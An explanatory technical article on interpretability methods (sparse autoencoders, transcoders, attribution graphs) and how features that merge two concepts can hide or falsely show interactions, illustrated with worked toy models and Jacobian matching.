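# Misstated concept interactions in sparse feature circuits and attribution graphs

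## How feature circuits are drawn, and how one node can hide an interaction

A feature circuit is a diagram of the steps by which a language model gets from a prompt to its next word. Drawing these diagrams is a large part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks compute. The nodes are features, which are units that researchers extract from the model's internal activity with a separately trained network. The arrows show how strongly each feature affects later features and the output. Researchers label each node by looking at the texts that activate its feature, using labels such as "Michael Jordan", "say a sport" or "rhymes with -ayed".

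A concept is a property that the model may represent or use, such as "red" or "plural", whether or not any feature matches it. Some features stand for two concepts at once. If a single feature covers both "red" and "square", whatever the model does to combine them happens inside one node. The diagram can then omit a step, add a step that the model never takes, or put a real step in the wrong layer. Understanding these errors requires knowing what the nodes are made of and where the numbers on the arrows come from.

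### The residual stream and the MLP layers

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers with two parts each. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (these are the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the update at one position roughly like this:

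x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Both parts add to the vector rather than overwrite it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the original token embedding plus everything that earlier parts have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. A part "reads" from the stream when it takes the vector as input and "writes" to it when it adds its output. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

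Labelling the neurons themselves would be simpler than training another network, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The standard explanation is superposition, which the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more properties than it has dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions. If the model stores 20,000 concepts there, some of their directions must overlap, and a readout of one concept also picks up a little of the concepts that overlap with it. This interference is tolerable because only a few of the concepts are present at any one token.

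### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and their features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the packing. It takes a vector x from the model and rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few directions, which it selects from a list much longer than x itself:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each feature has one row of the encoder matrix W_enc and one column of the decoder matrix W_dec. The dot product of its row with x, plus a bias, gives the feature's pre-activation. The rule σ sets most pre-activations to zero and keeps the rest, giving the activations z. Each active feature adds its decoder column, scaled by its activation, to the reconstruction x̂. Training brings x̂ closer to x while penalising or limiting the activity in z.

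Three choices of σ are common. ReLU passes positive pre-activations unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. JumpReLU passes a pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and otherwise outputs zero. TopK, the rule used in *Superposition Without Interference* (2026), keeps the K largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero. For all three, L0 is the average number of features active at a token.

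An SAE describes what a vector contains, but a circuit also needs the links between features in different layers. MLPs make those links hard to establish in general. The usual input-times-gradient estimate of an earlier SAE feature's contribution to a later one multiplies the earlier feature's activation by a gradient. That gradient passes through the MLP's neurons, so it changes from input to input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an experiment which finds that a feature for Polish surnames drives a later feature, but doesn't establish whether Polish surnames always drive it or whether English surnames would too.

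Their remedy was the transcoder, which had been proposed before but little explored. It has the same two equations as an SAE and a different target: it takes in what the MLP takes in, and training compares its output with the MLP's output. A transcoder feature therefore stands for a piece of computation, with an encoder row that detects something on the input side and a decoder column that writes something on the output side. Between transcoder features in different layers there is now only addition, as long as one leaves attention aside, and the direct link from feature i to a later feature j becomes

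(activation of i) × (decoder column of i · encoder row of j).

Only the activation depends on the prompt. The dot product is a fixed number computed from the trained weights. Shi and colleagues warn that this number is a property of the transcoder, and of the model only to the extent that the transcoder approximates the MLP well.

A transcoder whose features write only to the output of their own layer is a per-layer transcoder (PLT). With one PLT at every layer, the same concept tends to turn up as a fresh feature in layer after layer, and the diagrams fill with near-duplicates. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets a feature read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In the notation of Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training such networks, the reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is, in essence,

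m̂_ℓ = W_dec(1→ℓ) z_1 + W_dec(2→ℓ) z_2 + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) z_ℓ + b_ℓ

where z_1 holds the activations of the features that read at layer 1, and so on. A PLT keeps only the last of the matrix terms. The extra decoders make CLTs expensive. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper that built attribution graphs on CLTs, trained one with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and one with 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average L0 came to 88 for the small model and 235 for Haiku, with reconstruction errors of about 11.5% and 21.7%.

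### From features to an attribution graph

Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's output gives a replacement model, which computes with features instead of neurons. When run by itself, it only roughly matches the original model. The 10-million-feature version predicted the same next token as the 18-layer model on half of a test set, from which Ameisen and colleagues had removed the tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence. Errors in early layers feed into later ones and grow.

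To explain a particular prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model that is valid only for that prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activity. At each layer and token position, they add back, as a constant, the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws on every other) and the normalisation denominators (the values the model divides the stream by to control its size) at their recorded values. The local model then reproduces every activation and output score of the original on this prompt, and its only remaining nonlinearity is the features' activation function.

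The attribution graph is a drawing of this local model. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the candidate output tokens, and the constants just described, which appear as error nodes. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of s on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the sum over every linear path from the decoder of s to the encoder of t, either directly through the residual stream or through frozen attention heads. Because these paths are linear, a feature's incoming edges sum to its pre-activation, apart from a bias if the encoder has one. For example, if a feature has no bias and three incoming edges of 1.5, 0.7 and −0.4, its pre-activation is 1.8. Under JumpReLU with a threshold of 1, its activation is also 1.8.

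Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node stops there. One of the paper's examples is a garbled request for password-stealing malware. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not find out what had activated the features linked to refusal.

Freezing attention also leaves information out of the graph. Given a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. A year later, Draye and colleagues still listed frozen attention among the limitations of their library.

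A published attribution graph is smaller than the full graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes by a factor of about ten, which loses about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explains. They then group similar features by hand into supernodes, each drawn as one box. Sparse feature circuits, the other common type of diagram, have SAE features as nodes, and their numbers are estimated effects of interventions, usually over many prompts. In either type, a single node can stand for two concepts.

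### Checking the graph against the model

All these edges describe the local replacement model, and the original model may compute the same outputs in a different way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting, where many different algorithms produce the same ordered list. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the replacement model computes its results by the same steps as the original. Reconstruction error does not measure it. Ameisen and colleagues measure it by disturbing both models in the same way and comparing how they respond. One layer after a disturbance, the responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the mismatch grew considerably in later layers.

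The simplest disturbance is ablation, which means setting a feature's activation to zero to see what changes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of planning in the Qwen-3 models, describes how to do this for transcoder features. If z is the list of original activations and z′ is the same list with one entry set to zero, the method adds W_dec(z′ − z) to the output of the real MLP and then runs the rest of the model. If the later features and the output change as the graph predicts, that is some evidence that the graph is right.

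How much an experiment should increase trust in a diagram depends on which prediction it tests. With attention frozen, a direct edge from one feature to the next will nearly always pass, because the edge and the experiment both depend on the same decoder and encoder vectors. Ameisen and colleagues say of their own experiments that the real test is whether disturbing A changes C through B. When two concepts share a node, the diagram often has no B to test.

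### What counts as an interaction

Two concepts interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, use a formula of this kind for pairs of SAE features. It carries over to concepts a and b and an output y:

interaction = y(both) − y(a alone) − y(b alone) + y(neither)

The last term adds the baseline back, because both subtracted runs include it and the subtraction removes it once too often. If y is a weighted sum of the concepts plus a constant, the interaction is zero. Ma and colleagues prove the corresponding result for features, showing that individual effects account for all of the behaviour when everything downstream of the features amounts to a weighted sum plus a constant. A nonzero interaction means that y depends nonlinearly on the concepts. Its value can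 depend on what else is in the prompt, so Ma and colleagues average it over many backgrounds.

### Two models, one diagram

Take two very small models. Each receives two concepts, a and b, which are either present (1) or absent (0).

Model 1 computes y = 2 ReLU(a + b − 1).

Model 2 computes y = a + b.

| Concepts present | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| a alone | 0 | 1 |
| b alone | 0 | 1 |
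| a and b | 2 | 2 |
| Interaction | 2 | 0 |

Model 1 is an AND gate: a by itself does nothing, b by itself does nothing, and together they give 2. Model 2 adds.

Suppose a dictionary (an SAE or a transcoder) is trained on texts in which a and b always occur together or not at all. Both models then have the same inputs and the same outputs, 0 or 2, so the training data can't distinguish them. The sparsity penalty also tends to favour one active feature over two, so the dictionary may learn a merged feature c, "a and b", whose activation is 1 when both concepts are present and 0 when neither is. If it does, the diagram for either model on a prompt with both concepts is one arrow from c to y with the weight 1 × 2 = 2. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so the error nodes don't reveal the difference either.

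Ablating c does not distinguish model 1 from model 2, because the output drops from 2 to 0 in both. A researcher could correctly conclude that c matters, but would learn nothing about how a and b combine. The interaction formula for features can't be applied here either, since it needs two features and the diagram has one.

The encoder of c contains the rule for when c is active, but this rule shows how the dictionary combines the concepts, which may differ from how the model combines them. The rule could be ReLU(a + b − 1), which leaves c inactive when a occurs alone, or ReLU((a + b)/2), which makes c half active on a alone. Both rules give 1 when both concepts are present and 0 when neither is, so both fit the training texts perfectly. The first rule is right for model 1 and the second for model 2, but nothing in the training ensures that each model gets the right one.

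A prompt with a and without b distinguishes the two models, because model 1 outputs 0 and model 2 outputs 1. If c follows the strict rule, it is inactive on this prompt, and the missing 1 appears as an error node in a graph of model 2. This evidence is useful, but it is in the graph of a different prompt, which a researcher has to think of and run.

Separate nodes for a and b would have shown the difference between the models. In the graph of model 2, a and b would each have an arrow of weight 1 straight to y. In the graph of model 1, the arrows from a and b would meet at an intermediate node with a pre-activation of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and an arrow of weight 2 would run from that node to y. Ablating a and b separately would also distinguish the models. When both concepts are present, removing either one from model 1 lowers the output by 2, so the individual drops add up to 4, twice the drop from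 removing both. In model 2, each removal lowers the output by 1, so the individual drops add up to 2, the same as the drop from removing both.

### Three situations behind a merged node

A node that merges two concepts is sometimes correct. If the model has a unit that responds only when a and b are both present, as model 1 does, then a feature for "a and b" copies a real part of the computation, and splitting it would make the diagram worse. Shi and colleagues require saying what a merged feature should have recovered before calling it a mistake. The feature fails if the target is a list of human concepts, but it may be exactly correct if the target is the model's own organization. The best-known candidates for correct merged features are those in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9, and that lead to a sum ending in 5.

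In other cases the model represents the concepts along separate directions in the residual stream and combines them later. A merged node then covers the computation that combines them. That computation may be a sum, a threshold, or a series of operations across different layers, and an arrow of weight 2 is compatible with any of these. Such a diagram can predict the output correctly on every prompt where the concepts occur together, but it doesn't show the effect of each concept alone or the layer where they combine, which may be what the researcher wanted to know.

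A diagram can also show an interaction between concepts that are independent. This happens when model 2 is paired with the strict version of c. The label "a and b" suggests that the output will vanish when b is absent, but half of it remains. Olah gave a similar example using a toy model that processes each of its inputs separately. After training on data with one frequently repeated example, the transcoder had a feature for that whole example, which made the inputs look as if they depended on one another. Olah traces the danger to the move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE only describes what a vector contains, so it can be clumsy without misleading anyone about mechanism. A transcoder stands in for a computation, and it can closely match the results on the training data while using a different method, which may give different answers on inputs unlike that data.

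## Colour and shape: why dictionaries merge concepts that occur together

Merged features are a predictable result of how researchers train dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates the reason with coloured shapes. Suppose every input to a model describes a single circle, square or triangle that is red, green or blue. Six features can cover these inputs, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active at a time. So can nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square" or "red circle", with only one active at a time.

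If the model stores the six concepts as perpendicular unit vectors, a blue square gives the vector x = blue + square, whose length is √2. The six-feature dictionary rebuilds x from two features, each with an activation of 1. In the nine-feature dictionary, the decoder column for "blue square" points halfway between the two concepts, along (blue + square)/√2, and rebuilds x with a single activation of √2.

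| Dictionary | Features | L0 | L1 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Merged | 9 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0 |

L1 is the sum of the activations. Many training methods penalise it instead of L0, because a count of active features gives no gradient. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly, so their training losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the merged dictionary under both L0 and L1. The L1 comparison assumes decoder columns of length 1. Training methods usually enforce this, since otherwise the network could lower L1 without changing the reconstruction by making the columns longer and the activations smaller.

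Merging lowers L1 here, even though colour and shape are statistically independent, because every input has exactly one of each. If some inputs had a colour and no shape, the nine merged features could not represent them, because activations can't be negative and so nothing could cancel the unwanted shape. Merging is also less accurate when the two concepts differ in strength. If blue has strength 1 and square only 0.5, using the merged feature alone lowers L1 from 1.5 to about 1.06 but misses a tenth of the vector's squared length.

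The other drawback of merging is that it requires a larger dictionary. A hundred colours and a hundred shapes need 200 separate features or 10,000 merged ones. A small dictionary may therefore separate concepts that a larger one merges. A real dictionary would probably merge only the common combinations. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of "inspiring architecture", which may be too rare for a dictionary to learn as a single feature even if it learns "inspiring" and "architecture" separately.

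### Toy experiments with known concepts

In a toy model, researchers choose the concepts, so they can check whether an SAE recovers them. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) uses the smallest version of the colour-shape problem, with two "colours" x₁ and x₂ and two "shapes" y₁ and y₂. Each input contained one colour and one shape, and all four pairs were equally common. A small network compressed these inputs into two dimensions and reconstructed them. It stored x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions along one axis, and y₁ and y₂ in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. The researchers then trained SAEs on the two-dimensional vectors.

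In the first dataset, the two concepts in an input always had the same strength. The SAEs' features mostly pointed away from the axes and towards the pairs. Of the five SAEs the post shows in detail, only one had a feature for a single original concept. In the second dataset, the strengths varied independently, and the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly, across nearly all the learning rates and penalty strengths the researchers tried. In a third dataset, 75% of the inputs contained only one concept. More SAEs found the original concepts, but many still didn't.

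The first result is weaker than it looks. A commenter pointed out that when the strengths are always equal, all the data lie on the two diagonals of a square. If each concept has strength A, describing a point along the axes gives an L1 norm of 2A, while describing it along a diagonal gives √2·A. Evan Anders agreed that the dataset's true features were not the ones he had claimed, so the SAE wasn't really learning composed features there. He later said he no longer thought this setup was the best way to study the problem.

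The result for the second dataset holds up better, though not for the reason the commenter gave. A uniformly filled square has the same variance in every direction, so it doesn't vary most along the diagonals. The L1 penalty is still slightly lower along the diagonals, averaging about 0.94 compared with 1 along the axes when strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the third dataset, the same calculation gives about 0.63 along the axes and 0.77 along the diagonals, so the penalty is lower for the original concepts. The SAEs that missed them probably got stuck during training. Demian Till, whose earlier post had raised the worry about merging, suspected something similar in the first experiment, where few of the SAEs came close to the best solution.

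This toy model is also unusually favourable to merging. Two colours and two shapes make four pairs, so the merged dictionary needs no more features than the separate one.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, got a much more favourable result with concepts that occur independently. They used 10, 50 or 100 concepts in a 50-dimensional space, and each concept was present with probability 0.2. After training an SAE with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, they presented two concepts separately and then together. If the SAE keeps the concepts apart, the features active on the combined input should be those active on either concept alone. They measured the share of expected features that appeared, the share of active features that were expected, and the overlap between the two sets. The scores were mostly between 0.8 and 1.0. In a larger version with up to 5,000 concepts in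 1,000 dimensions, agreement was poor when the SAE had far fewer features than there were concepts, and improved sharply as the SAE grew.

A dictionary of pair features would have failed this test, because a "blue square" feature would be active on the combined input but not on either concept alone. SAEs stood to gain little from such features here, because when one concept is present, any particular second concept accompanies it only a fifth of the time, and 50 concepts form 1,225 pairs, far more than the 100 features of the widest SAE in that experiment. However, the test compares sets of active features and doesn't check that each feature stands for one concept. In a still more realistic version, with directions taken from a Gemma SAE, some very narrow SAEs also scored well, but the researchers warn that these may have given many different inputs the same coarse set of features.

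Real concepts are correlated, and correlation can cause mixing even without an L1 penalty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, mainly used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep a fixed average number of features per input and have no sparsity penalty. Their first toy model had five concepts, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. Concept 0 tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five concepts exactly. When the researchers started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, it drifted away, and the features for concepts 1 to 4 each took on a component of concept 0. When they made the correlations negative, these components became negative.

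A simplified case shows where these components come from. Suppose a has a feature and b has no room for one. The decoder bias can supply the average amount of b that occurs without a. To minimise squared error, a's feature should then add

(how often b occurs with a) − (how often b occurs without a).

If b accompanies a 60% of the time and occurs in 20% of the other inputs, the best feature for a writes a + 0.4b, so it is tilted towards b rather than fully merged with it. The b term is zero when the concepts are independent and negative when they occur together less often than chance. A researcher would probably label the tilted feature "a", but its outgoing arrows in a circuit diagram would include some of b's effect.

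In a larger model with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the concepts exactly. At 18 many features were still correct, but at 5 every feature mixed concepts. The SAE with an L0 of 5 still reconstructed better than a dictionary built from the true concepts and limited to the same L0, with a mean squared error of 2.73 against 4.88, so a researcher who chose between the two by reconstruction would discard the correct one.

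Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Across more than 100 tasks, small groups of SAE features from Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b classified text best at an L0 of about 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. If the toy results carry over to language models, a good deal of the mixing in published dictionaries comes from setting L0 too low.

### Features that come apart in GPT-2

To look for merged features in a real model, Leask and colleagues trained one SAE on the decoder columns of another. The first SAE had 49,152 features and was trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The second, called a meta-SAE, had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each column.

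The parts often made sense. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check this, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

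The parts also resembled the features of smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2. Replacing the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from such an SAE, and retraining the encoder, made its reconstructions only slightly worse. That fits the prediction that a larger dictionary combines what a smaller one keeps apart. Larger SAEs also learn new things. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half its size.

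It is less clear how much merging this demonstrates. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder columns, so the parts leave out a large share of what the features write. Some of that remainder may be specific to Einstein, and a model needs something specific to Einstein to recall facts about him. The experiment shows that many features write directions with recognisable shared parts, but it can't show that GPT-2 reads those parts separately.

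Bolik and colleagues found that the tidy behaviour of their toy model also breaks down in real models. They compared the features active on a noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" with those active on the same noun when adjectives were added, as in "yellow shovel". Typically 20% to 60% of the noun's features disappeared. A dictionary with a "yellow shovel" feature that replaces "shovel" would produce such losses, but there are other possible causes. Small overlaps between directions can push a feature below its threshold, and the model itself may represent a shovel differently when it is described as yellow. The losses were similar in SAEs designed to stop specific features from displacing general ones, which suggests that displacement isn't the main cause.

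### What one layer's activations leave open

Whether a "blue square" feature in an SAE is a mistake depends on how later layers use the information. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which describe the statistical structure of a layer's vectors, from features of the model, which the model's computations use. The post's example has red and blue squares and circles. If later layers read colour and shape independently, the model's features are the separate concepts. An SAE with four features will still learn the four combinations, because it is trained only on the vectors, not on how the model uses them.

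Favouring sparsity can also make an SAE merge too little, so researchers cannot simply correct for too much merging. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives an example in its authors' comments. The example has two groups of nine concepts, with three active in each group at a time. The separate dictionary has 18 features, of which 3 + 3 = 6 are active. The merged dictionary has 81 features, one for every pair across the groups, of which 3 × 3 = 9 are active. According to the comments, a well-tuned SAE should learn the separate dictionary, which is sparser. But the model may use the 81 pairs anyway, perhaps because they are convenient for a later computation.

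The example depends on measuring sparsity by L0. If exactly three concepts in each group are always active with strength 1, the nine pair features can together reconstruct the input with activations of √2/3 each. Their total L1 is about 4.24, compared with 6 for the separate features. The prediction about what the SAE will learn can therefore change with the sparsity penalty, even though the model stays the same.

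Real features have the same ambiguity. Wattenberg and Viégas cite an SAE study that found no general feature for English prepositions, but did find one for prepositions in scientific contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. The sparsity penalty could have produced these features, or they could be the model's own units if it combines concepts by something like multiplication. In that case, m concepts can produce up to m² directions for pairs, and a dictionary of pairs would be correct.

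Later layers can supply some of the missing evidence. The gradient of a later quantity with respect to a vector shows which changes to the vector would affect that quantity. If a later unit depends only on colour, its gradient has a component along the colour directions and none along the shape directions. Weights provide similar information, and interventions test these effects directly. However, ablating the merged feature cannot distinguish the AND gate from the model that adds. Training on both sides of an MLP does not guarantee separate features either. When a commenter asked whether transcoders would avoid the merging problem, the post's authors agreed that the standard versions have it too.

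Another commenter doubted that merging does much harm, because a researcher can combine the arrows from "red square" and "red circle" to a later feature and learn what red contributes. The authors replied that the same defence would work for raw neurons, which also contain all the information, and that the purpose of a decomposition is to find the model's own units. The commenter is right about later units that depend only on colour, but a unit that depends on both colour and shape is harder to recover because the diagram omits the step that combines them.

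### Two circuits for a blue-square detector

Consider a model that responds only to blue squares. Layer 1 stores colour and shape along separate directions, as in the first example, and a unit in layer 2 computes ReLU(blue + square − 1). It outputs 1 for a blue square and 0 for the other eight combinations. On a blue square, the two dictionaries for layer 1 give these circuits:

```
Separate features

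  blue   ---1---+
                +--> layer-2 unit: 1 + 1 - 1 = 1 --> output
  square ---1---+

Merged features

  blue square ---2---> layer-2 unit: 2 - 1 = 1 --> output
```

The 2 in the second circuit is the merged feature's activation, √2, times the dot product of its decoder column with the unit's input weights, also √2. Both circuits give the right output, but the second omits the step in which layer 2 combines blue with square. Its labels imply that layer 1 detects the blue square and layer 2 only passes the result on. A researcher who grouped the two "blue square" nodes into one supernode would remove layer 2's contribution from the diagram.

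The evidence for the missing step is in the inputs that the diagram leaves out. The nine merged features, each active at √2, would contribute the following amounts to the layer-2 unit before it subtracts 1:

| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every entry in the table is a colour's contribution plus a shape's contribution, so the unit receives the two concepts separately and its threshold combines them. If layer 1 had already computed "blue square" and stored it along its own direction, and layer 2 read only that direction, every entry except the one for blue squares would be zero. A researcher can calculate the table from the trained weights. The graph for a blue square contains only one of the nine entries, because the other eight features are inactive on that input. In a real model, the researcher would also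 have to work out which features belong in the table, and decoder columns that are only roughly sums of shared parts would make the additive pattern less exact.

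## The absolute value model: a merged feature that reports a false interaction

Olah's toy example of a false interaction, from August 2025, uses a model that returns the absolute value of every number in a list. The model needs two ReLU neurons per number:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

If x_1 is 0.7, the first neuron gives 0.7 and the second gives 0. If x_1 is −0.7, the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.7. Each output depends only on the input at the same position in the list.

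Olah trained transcoders to predict y from x. Each input was either zero or, with a fixed probability, a random value between −1 and 1. On this data the transcoders found the right solution almost exactly, with one feature for the positive half of each input and one for the negative half. He then left the model alone and changed the data, making some fraction of the examples copies of one point:

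p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

With enough copies, the transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

p × ReLU(λ(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) − b)

Here λ and b are numbers set by training. The feature detects p and writes p, so Olah calls it a datapoint feature. It would be correct for a model that had memorised p, and real models very likely do memorise some of their data. But the absolute value model treats p like any other input.

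### What the false edges predict

Take λ = 1 and b = 2. On p the feature's pre-activation is 3 − 2 = 1, and it writes 1 to each of the first three outputs, which is right. When only two of the three inputs are 1, the pre-activation is 0 and the feature is inactive. The two circuits on p look like this:

```
True model

  input 1 ---1---> output 1
  input 2 ---1---> output 2
  input 3 ---1---> output 3

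Datapoint feature

  input 1 ---1---+                       +---1---> output 1
  input 2 ---1---+--> "p": 3 - 2 = 1 ----+---1---> output 2
  input 3 ---1---+                       +---1---> output 3
```

Both circuits give the correct outputs, so no error node appears to show that one of them is wrong. The second circuit has a path from input 2 to output 1 that doesn't exist in the model. If that path were real, setting input 2 to zero would switch off the feature and erase all three outputs. In the model, doing this changes only output 2.

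As with the AND gate and the adding model, ablating the merged feature doesn't expose the mistake, so the experiment has to change one input by itself.

The interaction formula gives the size of the error. Suppose input 3 is held at 1, and inputs 1 and 2 are the two concepts. The datapoint feature writes 1 to output 1 when both concepts are on and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. In the true model, output 1 is already 1 when only input 1 is on, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0.

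The datapoint feature also distorts the features for inputs 1, 2 and 3. In a run where 5% of the examples were copies of p, Olah found that the transcoder still had these three features, but their weights had rotated so that p no longer activated them. Without the rotation, each of the first three outputs would have received 1 from its own feature and another 1 from the datapoint feature when the input was p.

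A simple encoder with this property is ReLU(x_1 − x_2/2 − x_3/2). Add the matching encoders for inputs 2 and 3, keep the features for the negative halves unchanged, and the whole transcoder gives these results:

| First three inputs | True outputs | Transcoder's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, −1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | ½, 1, ½ |

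Output 1 falls by half when input 2 is active alongside input 1, and recovers when input 3 is active too. In the true model, it stays at 1 in all three cases. Adding a bias to the rotated features could move the errors to other inputs, but it couldn't remove them all as long as a single feature handles the positive half of each input.

### Repetition and sparsity together

These errors remain after training because the datapoint feature reduces activity on p, where it replaces three features. Olah used a tanh version of the L1 penalty, which comes closer to counting active features. With plain L1, the transcoders learned duplicate features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives a formula for a penalty of this kind, in which the penalty for each feature is a coefficient times tanh(4 × activation × length of its decoder column). Leaving out the coefficient,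 the penalty on p is 3 × tanh(4) ≈ 3.00 for the three separate features and tanh(4√3) ≈ 1.00 for the datapoint feature.

Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product controlled whether datapoint features formed. The arithmetic suggests why. Each copy of p saves about twice the penalty coefficient, so the average saving per example is

2 × coefficient × fraction of copies.

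If either factor is near zero, the saving can't make up for errors like those in the table. At 5% repetition, the saving is only a tenth of the coefficient, which fits Olah's description of memorisation at that level as marginal.

To compare many runs, he scored how much each transcoder had memorised. For each feature, he measured the length of its output on p along the direction of p, then subtracted the largest amount that the feature writes to any one of the first three outputs. He counted negative results as zero and summed the scores of all features. A datapoint feature that writes (1, 1, 1) scores √3 − 1 ≈ 0.73, while an ordinary feature that writes (1, 0, 0) scores 0.

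Olah calls the measure crude. A feature that merged only two of the inputs and wrote (1, 1, 0) would score only 0.15, and the rotated features score zero because they are inactive on p. To examine single runs more closely, he compared each learned feature's contributions over a large sample of data with those of the expected features: positive halves, negative halves and the datapoint feature. This showed which expected features each learned feature resembled and how much of it they left unexplained.

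### The Jacobian

The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes per unit of a very small change in each input. The entry in row 1, column 2 is the response of output 1 to input 2. For the first three inputs and outputs on p, the tables are:

```
True model        Datapoint feature

1  0  0           1  1  1
0  1  0           1  1  1
0  0  1           1  1  1
```

The six off-diagonal 1s in the second table are the false dependencies. They appear even though the transcoder's output on p is perfect, because the Jacobian also depends on the transcoder's output at nearby inputs such as (1, 0.9, 1), which may never occur in the training data.

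The Jacobian also separates the AND gate from the adding model. Both output 2 when concepts a and b are present, but if a drops from 1 to 0.9, the AND gate's output falls to 1.8 and the adding model's to 1.9. The merged feature c matches the AND gate's slope only under the strict rule, ReLU(a + b − 1), and the adding model's slope only under the looser rule, ReLU((a + b)/2). A researcher who knew the Jacobian could therefore choose the right rule from texts in which a and b always occur together.

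Olah gives a deeper reason for looking at Jacobians. A layer's weights contain its mechanism, but many different sets of weights implement the same layer. For example, reordering the neurons, or doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights while halving its output weights, changes neither the layer's output nor its Jacobian. A ReLU layer's Jacobian is the sum of one matrix per active neuron, each the outer product of that neuron's output and input weights. Jacobians taken over many inputs therefore also reflect which neurons are active together.

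### Training a transcoder to match it

Jacobian matching adds a penalty to the transcoder's training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²_F

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. On p, the datapoint feature has a penalty of 6, 1 for each false entry. A shallower version with λ = 1/3 and b = 0 reduces the penalty to 2, and no single feature can do better. The rows of one feature's table are all multiples of the same row, but the true table has three independent rows.

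Computing the full penalty for a language model would take a huge amount of compute. In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model whose residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, one MLP's Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries at every token. Olah's version that needs less compute draws a random vector v and compares J_MLP·v with J_transcoder·v. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, can then estimate the penalty without building either Jacobian in full.

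The absolute value model shows how the estimate works. Let each entry of v be 1 or −1 at random. If the first three entries have the same sign, the false ones in each row add up to 2 or −2, and the squared length of the difference is 3 × 4 = 12. If one sign differs from the other two, two rows add up to 0 and the squared length is 4. The first case happens a quarter of the time, so the average is 12 × 1/4 + 4 × 3/4 = 6, which equals the full penalty.

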